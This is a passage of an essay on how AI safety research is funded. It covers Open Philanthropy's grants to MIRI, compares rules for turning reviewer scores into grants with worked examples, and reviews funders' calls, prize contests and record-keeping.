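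The 2017 grant drew the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy had been too easily persuaded. In the forum post *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a philosopher of science objected that such a large grant rested mainly on one anonymous reviewer. She had asked for the criteria and learned that Open Philanthropy didn't have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. She wanted a panel of experts and an open call for proposals.

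She was right that outsiders couldn't check the decision. But a panel might well have repeated the lukewarm verdict of 2016, and the dispute is over whether that would have been an improvement. It would have been more useful to know how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 10% chance of being excited by a result of no lasting value. If the funder asks one such researcher, that researcher's excitement is fairly good evidence that the result has value. If it asks twelve who judge independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be excited by a worthless result.

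### What happened to the agenda

Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support for MIRI. In 2019 it began to set the size of its MIRI grants by combining the judgements of a committee, and in 2020 it used the same method to award $7.7 million over two years. Its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the remainder of an earlier one would cover about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for those years.

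Eight months later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its most important research had "largely failed". That research was a separate programme that MIRI had started in 2017 and mostly kept private. The 2016 reviewers had never seen it, so its failure doesn't prove they were right. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

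In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. The Agent Foundations team left that year. An employee explained in the discussion of a MIRI newsletter (2024) that the leadership had too little hope in the team's work to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good on balance that the work existed. Some of the research has continued elsewhere. Abram Demski, a former member of the team, writes in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that grants and donations have paid for his work in 2025 and 2026.

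People still disagree about the old agenda. In a discussion of a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), another employee called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" for its time, because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He also said a later research push had been the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. A potential donor asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded and whether their goals had been valuable. Progress in AI has since come mainly from deep learning, which supports the advisers' view of relevance. But nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, so nobody knows which theory will be needed to do it.

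### What the case shows about agreement

The grants show that a funder can doubt an agenda and still pay for it. They also show that different kinds of agreement can affect one decision. Open Philanthropy disagreed with MIRI about which research was useful and counted this against MIRI, but it counted their shared values, especially those of effective altruism, in MIRI's favour. Considering shared values may be reasonable when a funder has to trust people to spend money well, but they are little evidence of whether those people's theorems matter.

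Christiano's optimism is hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the other advisers, but he had also collaborated with MIRI and may have shared some of its assumptions. The 2017 reviewer's enthusiasm is somewhat stronger evidence, since leading machine-learning researchers were rarely enthusiastic about MIRI's work. However, Open Philanthropy had been looking for someone who already cared about AI safety.

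None of this can establish whether the reviewers favoured conclusions they shared, because nobody measured their beliefs beforehand or had them judge comparable papers from a rival camp. Logical induction was also not among the papers that the outside experts reviewed in 2016, so the warmer verdict in 2017 could reflect a better result, a more sympathetic reviewer, or both.

### Five rules for the same scores

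Suppose a fund has $300,000 and two proposals that could each use all of it. Three reviewers give a theoretical proposal 9, 2 and 2 out of ten, and all three give an experimental one 5. Which proposal gets the money depends on the fund's rule.

| Rule | Theoretical (9, 2, 2) | Experimental (5, 5, 5) | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Nothing | $300,000 | Each extra point is worth the same, and reviewers' errors cancel |
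| One strong advocate suffices | $300,000 | Nothing | A few big successes matter most, and an advocate may see what others miss |
| Lottery among averages of 4 or more | 50% chance of $300,000 | 50% chance of $300,000 | Reviewers can spot bad work but can't rank the rest |
| Three regranters with $100,000 each | $100,000 | $200,000 | Good judgement is spread among people, and each mistake is affordable |
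| S-process | $100,000 | $200,000 | Reviewers can say how a project's value changes as it gets more money |

The theoretical proposal averages 4.3 and the experimental one 5, so ranking by average score favours the experiment. This makes sense if a project that deserves a 9 is only a little better than one that deserves an 8. But if each extra point doubles a project's value, a 2 is worth 4 units, a 5 is worth 32 and a 9 is worth 512. The theoretical proposal then averages 173 units and the experimental one 32.

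A fund can also work out how often the advocate has to be right. Assume that the theoretical proposal deserves a 9 if she is right and a 2 if she isn't. If every point is worth the same, she needs at least a 43% chance of being right for the proposal to beat one that is sure to deserve a 5. If each point doubles the value, she needs only about 5.5%. Two funders with the same scores can reasonably make opposite choices because they disagree about how much more valuable the best projects are.

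Funding every proposal that has a strong advocate has a serious weakness, because the highest score is often the one with the largest error. If a project deserves a 4 and reviewers' independent errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest of three scores will average 5.7 and the highest of ten 7.1. A fund that uses this rule should give every proposal the same number of reviewers. It should also limit how many proposals each reviewer can champion, because otherwise a reviewer could get all her friends' applications funded by scoring them highly.

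Scores of 9, 2 and 2 could also result from an agreement effect, if the first reviewer shares the proposal's view of future AI and the other two reject it. Had two of the three reviewers shared that view, the scores might have been 9, 9 and 2, and the theoretical proposal would also have won on its average. A fund that has recorded its reviewers' beliefs can check whether the reviewer who gave the 9 shares the proposal's view.

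Lotteries avoid this problem among the proposals that qualify, but not in deciding which proposals qualify. If the threshold were an average of 4.5, the theoretical proposal would never enter the draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. A lottery wastes information if reviewers can tell good proposals from very good ones. But when panels are as noisy as those described earlier, little information may be lost near the cut-off, where ordinary selection already depends partly on luck.

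Regranting gives several people, called regranters, their own budgets and lets each decide alone what to fund. Manifund, a website for charitable funding, has done this for AI safety. In the example, the advocate funds the theory and the other two fund the experiment. Regranting suits small early grants because a regranter who knows a little-known researcher can act quickly. But whoever picks the regranters can pick people who think alike. A single enthusiast can also fund a project that the others consider dangerous, so the fund needs a separate check for possible harm, whatever rule it uses to divide money.

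The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, uses a more elaborate method called the S-process. Instead of giving each proposal a single score, recommenders state how valuable the first dollar to an organisation would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Software then allocates small amounts on behalf of each recommender in turn, each time to the organisation where that recommender values the money most, given what it has already received. The funders decide how much influence each recommender gets.

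In a simplified version of the example, each reviewer controls $100,000, and the value of giving a project another dollar falls steadily from the reviewer's score to zero once the project has $300,000. The advocate starts at 9 for the theory. After she has spent her $100,000 on it, its value to her is still 6, above the experiment's starting value of 5, so she never switches. The others start at 5 for the experiment. After they have spent their combined $200,000 on it, its value to them is 1.7, still above the theory's 1.3, so they don't switch either. If the experiment had needed less money, the software would have directed the remainder to something else, while independent regranters might have paid for the experiment twice.

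The S-process lets a recommender support work that the others dislike, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will get much money. According to a comment under MIRI's 2024 newsletter, a network that applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers received relatively little. Dividing money can also leave a project with too little to be useful. If the theoretical team needs at least $200,000 to start, a grant of $100,000 may achieve nothing.

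### The case for supporting rival agendas

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) gives the classic argument for spreading effort across different lines of research. If every scientist joins the most promising line, the last few to join add very little, and some of them would do more good on a less promising one. A community can therefore do better if some members work on approaches that they all consider less likely to succeed. Kitcher noted that ambition can help, since a scientist who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded field.

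Suppose a funder has ten teams to divide between two agendas. With n teams, agenda A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) and agenda B with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), so each new team adds less than the one before. If all ten work on A, the chance of success is about 60%. If seven work on A and three on B, A's chance falls only to 58%, while B's rises from zero to 16%. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 65%. If the agendas rest on incompatible views of the problem, so that at most one can succeed, the chance that one does is the sum of the two, 74%.

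Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds a reason based on evidence. In his simulations, which use a model like the one behind O'Connor and Weatherall's work on polarisation, scientists who see everyone's results can all abandon the better option after a run of bad luck, and then nobody tests it again. Zollman illustrates the danger with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the bacterial theory. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right.

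Communities in the simulations found the better option more reliably, though more slowly, if their members had fewer contacts or held strong initial opinions. Communities that combined few contacts with very strong opinions did worse, because their members disagreed for too long. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later found, also in simulations, that having fewer contacts helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because researchers are few, samples are small or the options differ only slightly. Alignment is a small field with weak evidence on its main disputes, so it probably fits this description.

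One objection to spreading money is that it also keeps bad research going. Being unpopular is not evidence that an idea is good, and the large majority of neglected ideas deserve neglect. In the ten-team example, if B could reach at most a 2% chance of success instead of 20%, moving three teams to it would lower the overall chance slightly, from 59.6% to 59.0%. Splitting the teams could also do harm if an agenda needs at least eight of them to produce anything.

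The case for funding diverse agendas is stronger when extra money adds little to the leading agenda, the rival has a real chance, and later evidence can settle the dispute. Concentrating money makes more sense when reviewers can rank agendas reliably or when research needs a large team. Zollman's diversity is useful because it is temporary, but disputes about the relevance of alignment research may never produce a clear winner. A funder should therefore give an unpopular agenda a fixed period and say in advance what it hopes to see by the end. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2016, when it said that after two years MIRI would probably need a stronger case for its research, impressive results from newer work or some other new achievement. The favourable review then led it to make a three-year commitment well before the two years were up.

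The balance that matters is the one across the whole field. If other funders already spend 95% of their money on experiments with current models, a small fund that splits its budget evenly between those experiments and other work will hardly change the overall split. It may do more good by specialising in promising work that the others neglect.

### How funders chose in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research, with about $40 million available. It listed 21 research areas, including some theoretical work, and applicants began with an expression of interest of up to 300 words. Such a list helps applicants avoid wasting time, but it also means the funder applies its own view of relevance before any reviewer reads a proposal.

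AISI's Alignment Project and its partners have £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project chose its shortlist using five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. AISI then helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans, including their account of how the research would make a difference. In the first round, more than nine in ten of the rejected applications failed to reach the shortlist, so most decisions rested on the short initial form. An applicant with an unfamiliar view of the problem has little room on that form to explain why it matters, and can get AISI's help only after reaching the shortlist.

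EA Funds, which launched a fund for work on transformative AI in 2026, accepts applications from anyone at any time and expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Other funders define the subject first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* asked for research on risks that arise when AI agents belonging to different people interact. A narrow call like this makes proposals easier to compare. An open call is better at finding ideas the funder has missed, but only if the reviewers can recognise good ideas that don't fit their own views.

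An organisation with many funders may have fewer independent supporters than it appears. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund gets its money from four leading AI companies and several philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences therefore supports FAR.AI both directly and through the AI Safety Fund, and Tallinn supports it through two funds. The funds may still have judged FAR.AI separately, and it may well deserve the money, but another funder shouldn't treat the five supporters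 as five independent judgements.

### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

A funder can also pay people to challenge its views. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for several claims about AI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved those probabilities past stated thresholds. FTX collapsed before the contest ended.

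Open Philanthropy ran an AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants had to address either the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2043 or the probability that people would catastrophically lose control of it. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking. An essay could win by clarifying a concept or identifying the crux of a dispute, even if no judge changed their probability estimate.

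Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. One argued that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI soon. The other, by Quintin Pope, argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its alignment. Other winning essays argued that deceptive AI was unlikely to arise by default, or that AI trained to imitate people would probably be safe. Most of the winning essays thus gave reasons to worry less or to expect slower progress.

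The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a long rebuttal of Pope's essay because it had won. Under the winners' announcement, a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy had warned in the announcement that the essays didn't represent its settled taste in research, and that other researchers shouldn't treat their topics as the best ones to pursue. The warning was sensible, but applicants still learn from a major funder's prize what kind of argument it admires.

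The fact that the winning essays argued in the same direction doesn't prove that the judges were biased. If the judges already thought AI risk was fairly likely, essays arguing that it was less likely had more chance of telling them something new, which would be the reverse of an agreement effect. The judges might also have preferred arguments for a conclusion they hoped was true. To distinguish these explanations, a funder could have each judge record a probability before and after reading each essay, and ask a few outsiders with different views to score the same essays. Publishing how the judges' probabilities changed would also have answered the reader's question.

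### Records that make a decision checkable

A funder should record its reviewers' original scores, their views on the main disputes, and everyone it approached, including those who declined or were unimpressed. A list of the people Open Philanthropy approached about logical induction would have let later readers judge how surprising it was that one reviewer was enthusiastic.

The funder should write a short note recording the rule it used, the reason for the amount, and which proposals would have won under a different rule. It should also mark any grant that went ahead only because one reviewer championed it, so that it can compare these grants with the ones that everybody moderately liked. It will need patience, because if each championed project has a one in ten chance of being a great success, a fund that backs 20 of them has a 12% chance of seeing none.

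Supporters, sceptics and the applicants should each forecast what the project will achieve, as Soares did for the reviews. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* contains examples for existing organisations, including one on whether two qualifying organisations will publicly name the nonprofit Transluce's tools in official evaluations after 1 August 2026. Anyone can check the answer, but FutureSearch notes that many laboratories already use the tools privately, so the tools could be useful even if the answer is "no". The funder should pair a public test like this with a confidential question to the people who would use the work.

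Following up rejected proposals is especially informative after a lottery, because chance alone decided which proposals above the threshold were funded. The funder can then estimate what its money achieved by comparing the winners with the losers, provided it follows up both equally carefully.
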